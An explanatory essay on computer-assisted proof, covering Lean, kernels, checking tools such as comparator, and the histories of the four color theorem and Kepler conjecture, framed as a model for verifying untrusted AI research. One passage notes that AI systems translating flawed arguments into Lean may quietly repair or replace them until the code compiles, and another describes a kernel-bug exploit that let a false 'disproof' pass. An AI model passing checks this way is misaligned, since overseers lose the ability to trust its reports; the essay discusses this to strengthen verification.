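# Computer-assisted mathematics as a model for dividing research between people and machines

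## How people and machines can share a proof

In computer-assisted mathematics, a program does part of the work of proving a theorem. The approach became widely known in 1976 with the proof of the four color theorem, in which a computer worked through too many cases for anyone to check by hand. For most of the fifty years since, people came up with the ideas and planned the proofs, while machines worked through cases and checked steps.

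That description no longer fits. In October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". This raises the question of whether people still choose the direction of the work if machines do both the searching and the checking.

A project from August 2026 suggests how small the human share of the work can be. Anthropic set its AI model Claude to rewriting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a language that a computer can check. The theorem, which has had a human proof since the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for eleven days. Anthropic reported that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the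 one-line statement of the theorem, which specified what Claude had to prove.

People who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, look to mathematics because they may soon want AI systems to do research whose results would be too risky to accept without checking. In mathematics, a person can accept a proof from a wholly untrusted source if it proves the right statement and a reliable program has checked its steps.

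### Seven tasks and a small example

Joining every pair of six points takes fifteen lines. If each line is colored either red or blue, some three of the points will always have all three lines between them in one color, but this isn't always true with five points.

A program can establish both claims by brute force. Six points have 15 lines and 20 triangles, and two color choices per line give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colorings. The program checks every coloring and finds a one-colored triangle each time. Five points have ten lines and 1,024 colorings, and 12 of those contain no one-colored triangle. All 12 are the same picture with the points shuffled, a red pentagon with a blue five-pointed star inside it.

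The division of labor in a piece of mathematics is the record of who, person or machine, did each of seven tasks.

| Task | In the six-point problem | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Deciding that one-colored triangles are worth asking about | Person |
| Stating it | "Every coloring has three different points whose three lines share a color" | Person |
| Choosing the route | Trying every coloring instead of looking for an argument | Person |
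| Inventing the key ideas | Hardly anything: noticing that the list of colorings is finite and short | Person |
| Searching and carrying out the steps | Going through 32,768 colorings | Machine |
| Checking | Testing the triangles; making sure that the program skips no coloring | Machine for the first, person for the second |
| Explaining | Giving a reason why six points force a triangle | Nobody |

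The search leaves the last row empty, but a reason exists. Five lines leave any one of the six points, so at least three of them share a color, say red. If any line between the far ends of those three is red, it completes a red triangle with the first point. If none is red, the three lines between them form a blue triangle. This proof needs one idea and almost no searching, and it also explains why the result is true. The choice between searching and reasoning therefore determines much of how people and machines divide the work that follows.

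Strategic direction means the first three tasks: choosing the problem, stating it precisely and choosing the route. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, described a similar role in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). He likened the mathematician to a program manager "who sets the architecture of the project" while people around the world fill the holes. Machines now fill many of them. People and machines can also divide the three tasks. In the Fermat project, people chose the theorem and wrote its statement, but Claude's agents wrote the intermediate statements, which is a large part of choosing the route.

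### Why checking is easier than finding

Anyone who receives the pentagon coloring can check in a minute that none of its ten triangles has three sides of the same color. Finding such a coloring takes only a little longer, because about one in 85 random colorings works.

The gap between finding a solution and checking one grows quickly with the size of the problem. For example, the lines between 17 points can be colored with two colors so that no four points have all six lines between them in the same color. There are 136 lines and about 9 × 10⁴⁰ ways to color them, far too many for any computer to list, but a program can check a proposed coloring by looking at only 2,380 sets of four points. In machine-checkable search, one program looks for an object or a proof by any method, and a separate program accepts or rejects the result without relying on how it was found.

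With 18 points no such coloring exists, and no single example can show this, so it needs a proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago: a proof is a list of formal statements in which each entry is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form A and the other of the form "A implies B", where B is the new entry. A clerk or a program can check the list without any insight, by confirming that each line is an axiom or finding the two earlier lines that justify it. Writing the list is harder, because at every step there are infinitely many legal next lines and the rules don't indicate which are useful. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists.

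Mathematicians write proofs in prose that leaves some steps for an expert reader to fill in. They do not publish lists of every step, and Nesterov, who calls the picture of proof as absolute "a convenient lie", knows of none who ever tried to. A machine can check a prose proof only after it has been formalized, meaning rewritten in a formal language.

### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software that reads statements and proofs written in a formal language and checks every step. Most of the recent work uses Lean. De Moura wrote the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib, a shared collection of definitions and theorems that now runs to 2.5 million lines.

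Here is a complete theorem in Lean, shortened from an example in the encyclopedia entry *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q. The text between the colon and the `:=` is the formal statement, the theorem as written for the proof assistant: if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. Everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` opens a series of tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. `intro h` assumes that p and q hold and names that assumption h, which leaves "q and p" to prove. The last line proves this by taking the right half of h and then the left half.

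Lean's tactics can be long, clever and full of bugs, and an AI system may have chosen them. This matters little, because they produce a fully written-out proof, which the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks against the rules of the logic. Trust in the whole system therefore rests on the kernel, which accepts or rejects what the tactics propose (course notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*).

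The kernel also needs axioms to start from, and Lean has three standard ones. In effect, the first treats statements that imply each other as equal, the second allows picking a member from anything non-empty, and the third makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a given theorem. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, the gap appears in that list as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that if any other unfamiliar axiom appears, the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

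In principle, the tactic `decide` can settle a finite claim like the six-point one by evaluating it. One variant runs compiled code, which can be much faster, but it accepts the result through an additional axiom, so users have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

### Buzzard's four questions

It is now common to read that a new theorem's proof has been checked in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how much to believe this claim in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. A reader should ask whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. These precautions matter most for code that no person has read. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately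 malicious ones because both call for the same defenses.

Compiling a large proof can take more memory than a mathematician's own computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox in case it did something like delete his files. His machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

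Code that compiles may still not prove the claimed theorem. It may contain a `sorry` or an invented axiom, or it may change what the symbols mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can override Lean's definition of the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The tool `comparator` guards against these problems. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the finished proof, replays it through the kernel and checks whether it proves the statement in the trusted file.

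Kernel bugs are rare, but they do occur. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel skipped a check on certain self-referring data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers posted a fix within the hour. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a separate checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. The copy of nanoda used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

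Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared using such a checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that a search with an OpenAI system had found further mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. However, people found those mistakes by looking for them, which is an easier test for a checker than a false theorem that somebody has published.

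Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so an error in its checking algorithm cannot let a false theorem through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof, which Lean's official kernel checked, assumes that set theory is consistent. A second version of con-leche, written in another programming language, guards against compiler faults. Both versions were among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026) reports that this proof met all four of Buzzard's conditions.

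Good answers to all four questions establish the theorem, but they don't show that a prose proof accompanying the code is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system translating a faulty written argument into Lean may quietly repair or replace it until the code compiles, so the article can still be wrong even though the theorem is true. Good answers also don't explain why the theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" for anyone who has not studied the argument.

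### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Compilers, `comparator` and extra kernels can deal with three of Buzzard's questions. The match between the formal statement and the theorem somebody meant is different, because one side of the comparison is in a person's head. Suppose someone tries to state the triangle claim for five points, where it is false:

```
theorem triangle (c : Fin 5 → Fin 5 → Bool) :
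    ∃ x y z, c x y = c y z ∧ c y z = c x z :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, rfl, rfl⟩
```

In words, for any coloring c of the lines among five points, there are points x, y and z whose three lines share a color. The proof is valid, but the author forgot to require three different points. The proof uses the first point for x, y and z, so the "three lines" are all the same. There is no bug, extra axiom or `sorry`, yet anyone who reads the theorem in the natural way will believe something false.

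Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a subtler case. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 on is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Instead of requiring two primes to sum to the even number, Karazoupis required only that their sum minus the number be 0, a condition that 3 and 3 meet for every even number from 6 on. All six kernel checks accepted the proof.

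A mistake that makes a formal statement false does less damage than one that makes it too easy to prove, because a finished proof rules out the first kind but not the second. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will ever compile. He applies the same reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He writes that the best evidence that they are right is that the proof goes through. This is decent evidence for a classification, since a wrong definition would usually leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false, but a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be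 no evidence that its definitions were right.

It is hard to say how often such slips occur. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files, which AI had written. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen sentences on the site had claimed more than the files proved. These figures come from only one small site. In AI safety, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announced a wager that within a year some AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result would pass `comparator`, draw the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take 48 hours or more to expose as flawed.

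How much a person has to read depends on the problem. Mathlib already contains statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked them against the mathematics, so a newcomer with a proof of either can cite the library's statement. Mathlib has no such entry for the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture alone took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

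## The four color theorem, 1976 to 2005

The four color theorem is the statement that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point do not count as neighbors. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether four colors were always enough, after noticing that they were enough for the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

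### The smallest map that needs five colors

The proof replaces the map with a network. Each country becomes a point, and lines drawn across the common borders join the points of neighboring countries. The task is then to color the points so that no line joins two of the same color. Adding lines can only make this harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, networks in which every region, including the outer one, has three sides.

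Suppose the theorem is false. Then some triangulations need five colors, and the smallest counterexample is one of these with the fewest points. Four colors are enough for any triangulation with fewer points. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, saw how to look for a contradiction. He needed an unavoidable set, which is a list of small pieces of network, called configurations, such that every triangulation contains at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be reducible, which means that the smallest counterexample cannot contain it. A list with both properties proves the theorem.

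Kempe's own list came from Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of points, lines and regions. In a triangulation every region has three sides and every line borders two regions, so 3F = 2E. Putting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives V − E/3 = 2, or 6V − 2E = 12. The charge of a point is defined as 6 minus its degree, the number of lines that end there. Every line has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2E, and the charges add up to 6V − 2E, which is always 12. For example, if a football with 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons is treated as a map of 32 countries, each pentagon has charge 1 and each hexagon has charge 0.

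Because the total is positive, some point has a positive charge and therefore a degree of five or less. Kempe tried to show that no such point can occur in the smallest counterexample.

### Reducing a point of degree four

We can remove a point of degree three, color the rest with four colors, and put the point back in a color that its three neighbors don't use. The same method works for a point of degree four unless its neighbors have four different colors. Suppose these are red to the north, green to the east, blue to the south and yellow to the west.

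The northern point and all the points that can be reached from it through only red and blue points form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain gives another valid coloring, because any point that borders the chain from outside is green or yellow. The next step depends on whether the chain reaches the southern point.

- If it doesn't, the swap turns the northern point blue while the southern one stays blue. Red is now free for the missing point.
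- If it does, a path of red and blue points runs from north to south. Together with the missing point, the path makes a closed loop with the eastern point on one side and the western point on the other. A green and yellow chain that starts in the east can't cross the loop, so swapping its colors turns the eastern point yellow and leaves the western one yellow. Green is now free.

Either way, four colors are enough for the whole network, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five.

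Kempe believed he had dealt with degree five in the same way. If five neighbors use all four colors, one color appears twice, and he used two swaps to remove it. Each swap is valid by itself, but the first can break the chain that made the second safe. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890, eleven years after Kempe published.

### How discharging forces configurations to appear

Nobody could show that a single point of degree five is reducible, so later mathematicians replaced it on the list with larger configurations. To prove that such a list is unavoidable, they used discharging, a method invented by Heinrich Heesch of Hannover. The smallest counterexample has no points of degree four or less, so only its points of degree five have a positive charge. Discharging moves charge between points by a fixed rule but keeps the total at 12, so some point must end up positive. The possible surroundings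 of a positive point make up the list.

In one simple rule, every point of degree five gives 1/5 of a unit to each neighbor of degree seven or more. Suppose that no point of degree five is next to a point of degree five or six. Then each point of degree five ends at 0. Points of degree six start at 0 and receive nothing. A point of degree seven starts at −1, so it can become positive only if at least six of its neighbors have degree five. Its seven neighbors form a ring, so any six of them include two that are side by side. In a triangulation a line joins those two, which the assumption rules out. A point of degree k, with k at least eight, receives at most k/5 and ends at 6 − 4k/5 or less, which is negative.

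No point would end up positive, yet the total is 12. So the smallest counterexample must contain either two adjacent points of degree five or a point of degree five next to one of degree six. Neither pair is known to be reducible, so this list doesn't prove the theorem. More elaborate rules produce longer lists of larger configurations, and it takes skill to find rules that produce only reducible ones.

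Testing a larger configuration requires checking the colorings of its ring, the circle of points around it. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, describes the first large success, a diamond of four points of degree five that George Birkhoff reduced in 1913. Its ring has six points and 31 essentially different colorings. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 extend after Kempe swaps. A ring of 14 points has 199,291 colorings, so this half of the proof needed a computer.

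### Who did what in 1976

People chose and stated the problem and found the general route to a proof before there were computers to help. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), credits Heesch with developing both main ingredients, reducibility and discharging, though others had also worked on reducibility. Heesch expected a list of about 10,000 configurations. In the 1960s Karl Dürre wrote a program for him to test whether a configuration was reducible.

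The computing time needed for these tests nearly stopped the project. One configuration with a ring of 14 took a computer 26 hours to test, and each extra point in the ring multiplied the time by about four. Appel and Haken estimated that testing a thousand configurations with rings of 18 would take more than 11 years.

Haken's main strategic decision was to improve the discharging rules instead of collecting more reducible configurations. "The weakest point is always the one you should improve", he said later. He and Appel spent about nine tenths of their time on unavoidable sets, while their competitors did the reverse. To save computing time, they avoided configurations with any of three features that Heesch had never seen in a reducible one. Nobody has proved that these features rule out reducibility, but Appel and Haken's proof did not depend on that, because the computer tested every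 configuration in the final list.

In the final version, people did the discharging by hand, using 487 rules and working through about 10,000 neighborhoods of positive points. The computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. If it could not reduce one within 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the machine, the researchers looked for a replacement. When a neighborhood contained nothing reducible, they changed the discharging rules, and the computer's results led them to make about 500 such changes.

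Accounts of the proof disagree about the size of the list. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936 configurations. Appel and Haken then removed duplicates and any configuration that contained a smaller one on the list, which left 1,482 in the published proof of 1977. This is the number they give. They later reduced the list to 1,405. Thomas gives 1,476 without explaining the difference.

### The program that surprised its authors

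The computer had also done some of the discharging earlier. Appel and Haken wrote a program for this in 1972 and spent more than two years studying its output and improving the program. At first they could predict what it would do. In early 1975, they recalled, it began to act "like a chess-playing machine", combining the tricks they had taught it into strategies that were "often much cleverer than those we would have tried". They concluded that it was superior in some intellectual parts of the work as well as in the mechanical ones.

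It is hard to judge how clever Appel and Haken's program was, because they gave no example of a strategy it produced, and people had supplied the tricks it combined. They stopped using it late in 1975, when they wanted to let charge jump over barriers of points of degree six, which would have meant rewriting much of the program. They did the discharging by hand instead, because that let them change one rule at a time. Any contribution the program made to the published rules came through what they had learned from it.

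In this first case, however, the machine worked out some of the plan for a while, and people then took over an enormous amount of repetitive work because they were more flexible. The usual picture of human planning and machine drudgery is therefore too simple here. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to read and reread the hand-worked pages, and Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 of them. She found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors, and corrected all but 50 herself.

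### A proof that nobody can survey

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave the best-known argument against treating the 1976 proof as an ordinary one. He argued that mathematicians accept a proof because they can survey it, meaning they can go through the whole argument and see that it holds. Nobody could do that with the reducibility tests. He concluded that believing the theorem meant relying on something like an experiment run on a computer, and that calling it a theorem changed the meaning of "proof".

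Appel and Haken had already conceded that checking the reducibility tests by hand was virtually impossible, but they replied that for routine calculations it is probably more efficient to check a program than to check hand computations. One of the journal's referees, Jean Mayer, went through the discharging in detail, and another, Frank Allaire, checked the reducibility results with his own program. Ted Swart, who had been close to a proof himself, pointed out that computers, unlike people, don't get tired.

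The proof's later history supports them on this point. The most serious known mistake was in the part that people were supposed to be able to survey. Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, found it while checking the discharging for his master's thesis, and Haken needed two weeks to correct it. Schmidt got through about 40 percent of that part in a year. Tymoczko's argument places the weakness in the computer's half, but a proof that people could survey in principle isn't much safer if nobody has surveyed it.

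The replies do not address the mathematician Ian Stewart's complaint that the proof gives no reason why the theorem is true, and that the existence of a suitable list looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

### Shorter lists and simpler tests

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the 1976 proof to convince themselves that the theorem was true, but soon gave up. They wrote in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) that the use of a computer might be "a necessary evil", but that they found the unchecked human part of the proof more disturbing. They spent a year making their own proof along the same lines, with fewer than half as many configurations and far fewer rules.

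They also used a computer to check the discharging. They wrote that half of the proof in a formal language, in about 13,000 lines that a person could check in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. Two of Thomas's students and a student in Slovenia then checked the results independently, partly with their own programs. Thomas admitted that nobody had proved the compiler or the hardware correct, but he argued that the same computer error was very unlikely to appear on every machine and compiler, and far less likely than a human slip in the same amount of casework.

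Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, simplified the reasoning but used more computing. A configuration is D-reducible if, as in the method for degree four, one can remove it, color the rest, and swap colors until the coloring extends. More than half of the configurations in the 1997 list need a stronger method, which replaces the configuration with something smaller and requires a check that the replacement is safe. After testing more than 130,000 configurations, Steinberger found a list that needs no such replacements. He could check it with the 1997 programs after very minor changes.

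| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring | Who checked the discharging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 | 487 | 14 | People |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 32 | 14 | Machine |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | 42 | 16 | Machine |

### Gonthier's formal proof

Running a program again on other computers guards against faulty hardware, but not against a mistake in the program. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, calls programmer error the most common cause of "computer" error in *Formal Proof* (2008). In 2000 he started with part of the 1997 code and proved in the proof assistant Coq that it met its specification. He then decided that the only way to settle whether the specification was right was to formalize the whole theorem. He finished in 2005 by his own account, although Wilson dates the result to September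 2004.

The reducibility tests were too long to write out as logical steps. Gonthier wrote a testing procedure inside Coq and proved that any configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq then only had to run the procedure, and a test with 20 million cases needed a few lines of proof. This computation had worried mathematicians in 1976, but it was the easiest part to formalize and required a few months of part-time work. The theory of networks took a few years, because earlier authors had relied on pictures and on facts that everyone in the field took for granted.

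Gonthier's first complete theorem was about "hypermaps", which describe a map by three permutations of a finite set. A reader would have had to understand some 5,000 lines of technical definitions to see that it was the four color theorem. So he proved a second version about regions of the ordinary plane. Its statement depends on about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. As Steinberger pointed out, a skeptic who trusts the proof checker can skip the 60,000 lines of proof and read only the definitions and the statement.

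People supplied the whole argument in this project, and Coq checked it. This directly answers Tymoczko's worry about unchecked steps, though a reader still relies on a machine. The project did not make the theorem much easier to understand, but Gonthier found some new mathematics along the way, including what he believed was a new definition of a planar network. He thought that finding new mathematics in this way might be the most promising use of formal proof.

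### A new proof in 2026

In March 2026 six mathematicians and computer scientists posted another proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), which they revised in October. The earlier proofs guarantee one place where a map can be reduced, while this one guarantees a number of separate places that grows in proportion to the size of the map. A program can therefore reduce many of them in one round, and the time needed to color a map with n countries grows like n log n instead of the n² of the 1997 method. For a million countries, n² is a trillion and n log₂ n is about 20 million.

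To find so many places, the team had to look in "flat" areas, where every point has degree six and there is no charge to exploit. This took more than 8,200 configurations, all D-reducible. The team used a program to find neighborhoods that contained none of the configurations found so far, and added new configurations until the program found no more such neighborhoods. They also grouped more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighborhoods into few enough classes for a computer to handle. The final checks took a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores.

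People again chose the problem and designed the argument, but the machine did more of the work. Appel and Haken's family had read through their configurations one by one, whereas Inoue and colleagues write that no human needs to look at theirs. They did not produce a formal proof, partly because their calculation is much larger than Gonthier's and runs in C++. Anyone can rerun the published code, but the proof still depends on people having read the programs correctly. The team also asked Google's AI model Gemini to check the proof and code, but noted that this did not guarantee they were correct.

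One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, is still not satisfied. "What I would like is a proof without the use of a computer," he said in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

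## The Kepler conjecture and its formal proof, 1998 to 2017

In 1998, 22 years after the four color proof, Thomas Hales of the University of Michigan and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. It relied so heavily on computing that twelve referees gave up checking it after four years. In response, Hales started a project to have machines check the whole proof, which first required rewriting most of the human argument.

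The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls in that pyramid fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Other ways of stacking the same layers are equally dense. Johannes Kepler made the claim in 1611 in a booklet about snowflakes.

### From infinitely many balls to a few

A packing contains infinitely many balls, and a proof has to cover every way of placing them. One way to start is to divide space into Voronoi cells. A ball's cell contains the points closer to its center than to the center of any other ball. In the orange pyramid, every cell is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and its cell has volume 4√2, so the ball fills π/√18 of its cell.

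If no cell could be smaller than this, the conjecture would follow immediately. But twelve balls can surround another so that the central ball's cell is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller. The ball fills about 75.5 percent of that cell. Regular dodecahedra leave gaps when stacked, so other cells nearby have to be larger, and a proof must account for them.

In 1953 the Hungarian geometer László Fejes Tóth proposed using weighted averages of the volumes of up to 13 neighboring cells. The conjecture would follow if no such average was smaller than the volume of the rhombic dodecahedron. Each average depended on only finitely many coordinates, and in 1964 he suggested that computers might find the minimum approximately. Hales (1998), in *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture*, warned that a plan of this kind can fail without settling the conjecture, because a small cluster of balls could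 beat the proposed bound even if Kepler was right about whole packings.

Space can be divided in infinitely many ways, and each gives a different finite problem. Hales tried one in about 1989, ran into technical trouble, and returned in 1994 with a hybrid of two standard divisions. In *A Formulation of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales advised reworking the formulation whenever the technical difficulties became too great, instead of confronting them directly. He had learned in 1993 that computers could rigorously prove the kind of inequality he needed, which was a key reason he put all his effort into the problem.

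*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) describes the final form of the finite problem. A ball of radius 1 sits at the origin, and the center of any other ball is at least 2 away. Each center at a distance t between 2 and 2.52 gets the weight (2.52 − t)/0.52, which falls from 1 for a touching ball to 0 at 2.52. The claim is that these weights never add up to more than 12. In the orange pyramid, twelve balls touch the central one and the next nearest centers are √8, or about 2.83, away, so the total is exactly 12. The claim only needs to be proved for clusters of at most 15 surrounding balls.

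### The three computations

The proof uses nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities about lengths, angles and volumes. They have at most six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. A computer can't test every value of a variable, but it can work with whole intervals. For example, it could prove that x(3 − x) is greater than 1.4 for every x from 1 to 2. Both factors lie between 1 and 2, so the product lies between 1 and 4, a range too wide to prove the claim. The computer then cuts the interval at 1.5. In each half, one factor is at least 1 and the other at least 1.5, so the product is at least 1.5, which proves the claim.

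With six variables, halving every side of a box produces 64 smaller boxes. Subdivision alone soon becomes too slow, so the programs also use derivatives to get tighter bounds. For the formal proof, the team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces.

**Tame graphs.** Suppose some cluster breaks the bound of 12. Projecting the centers of its outer balls onto the surface of the central ball and joining those that are close together gives a network without crossings, much like the ones in the four color proof. Hales showed that the network of any counterexample must be "tame", meaning it meets a long list of conditions. In the final version, for instance, its faces have between three and six sides.

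A program builds all tame graphs by starting from a polygon and dividing it repeatedly, dropping any graph that can no longer become tame. In the formal proof, it went through about two billion graphs and produced a list of 18,762. The list must include every tame graph, but it may also include some that aren't tame, because a later step will rule them out.

**Linear programs.** Each graph on the list comes with conditions that the distances and angles in a real cluster would have to meet. Most of these are nonlinear and hard to handle together, so the proof replaces them with weaker linear ones. Hales and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a graph leads to the conditions x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3. Write y for x² and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. This leaves three linear conditions:

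- x ≥ 2
- y ≥ 4
- x + y ≤ 3

The first two constraints make x + y at least 6, so no numbers satisfy all three. Dropping the requirement that y is the square of x can't remove any solutions, so the original conditions have no solution either. Therefore, no cluster of balls can have that graph.

Larger examples require finding what multiple of each condition to add. Take x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6, with x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. Adding 0.7 times the first condition to the second gives 1.7x + 0.006y ≤ 8.205, but the left side is at least 8.5 because x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0, so the conditions can't all hold. An ordinary solver can find multipliers like 0.7, and nobody needs to trust it because the proof assistant can check the result by multiplying and adding.

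The linear conditions were too weak for about half of the graphs, so a program split each of these problems into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a for some number a. This brought the total to 43,078 linear programs.

### Four years of refereeing

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the 1998 proof to a panel led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. Much of the work took place in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The referees checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct in every case, but there was too much code for them to read, and they only glanced at the program that listed the tame graphs. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) gives totals of more than 50,000 lines for Hales's calculations and 137,000 for Ferguson's, many of them copied from one another. The 1997 proof of the four color theorem used fewer than 3,000.

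The referees finally said they were 99 percent certain that the proof was right. Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal that later published the formal proof, said in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that they "did not have the time or energy to verify everything comprehensively".

The computer calculations were only part of what made the proof hard to referee. Hales and Ferguson had submitted a series of papers written over several years, and the notation changed from one paper to the next. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wondered in a letter to Hales whether the referees would have reached a definite answer with a clearer manuscript. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal in 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

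### Flyspeck

In January 2003, while the paper was still unpublished, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. The name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) admits that he started the project out of frustration and "in an effort to bypass the referees". The team finished on August 10, 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work, and published its official account in 2017.

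"A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture" has 22 authors, most of them from groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. According to the announcement of Flyspeck's completion, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized the list of tame graphs, Alexey Solovyev was chief programmer, Hoang Le Truong was in charge of formalizing the text, and John Harrison supplied libraries of basic mathematics. Once the team had fixed the definitions and the statements of the lemmas, anyone could prove a lemma anywhere and by any method. Hales recalls that "the anarchy was barely controlled" at times. The project ended up with three slightly different libraries for lists, and one popular command had a Vietnamese name, *nhanh*, meaning "fast".

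The team used two proof assistants. Bauer and Nipkow worked in Isabelle, which can translate a formula into an ordinary program, run it and accept the answer as a theorem. Everyone else used HOL Light, whose kernel is a few hundred lines long and doesn't allow this shortcut, so even adding two numbers means proving a theorem. Ordinary code could check the inequalities in about 10 hours, but HOL Light needed about 5,000 processor hours on Microsoft's cloud. Checking the linear programs took about 15 hours on one computer, the graphs a few hours, and the main part of the text about five hours. Mark Adams, one of the project's managers, put the number of elementary logical steps in the billions.

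### Assembling and auditing the theorem

The formal statement is about counting points. For every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centers. Dividing by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and the second term shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. The team deliberately kept volume out of the statement, so a reader has fewer definitions to check. It also proved some simple facts about the definitions that remained, for example that the formal π agrees with a well-known series for it.

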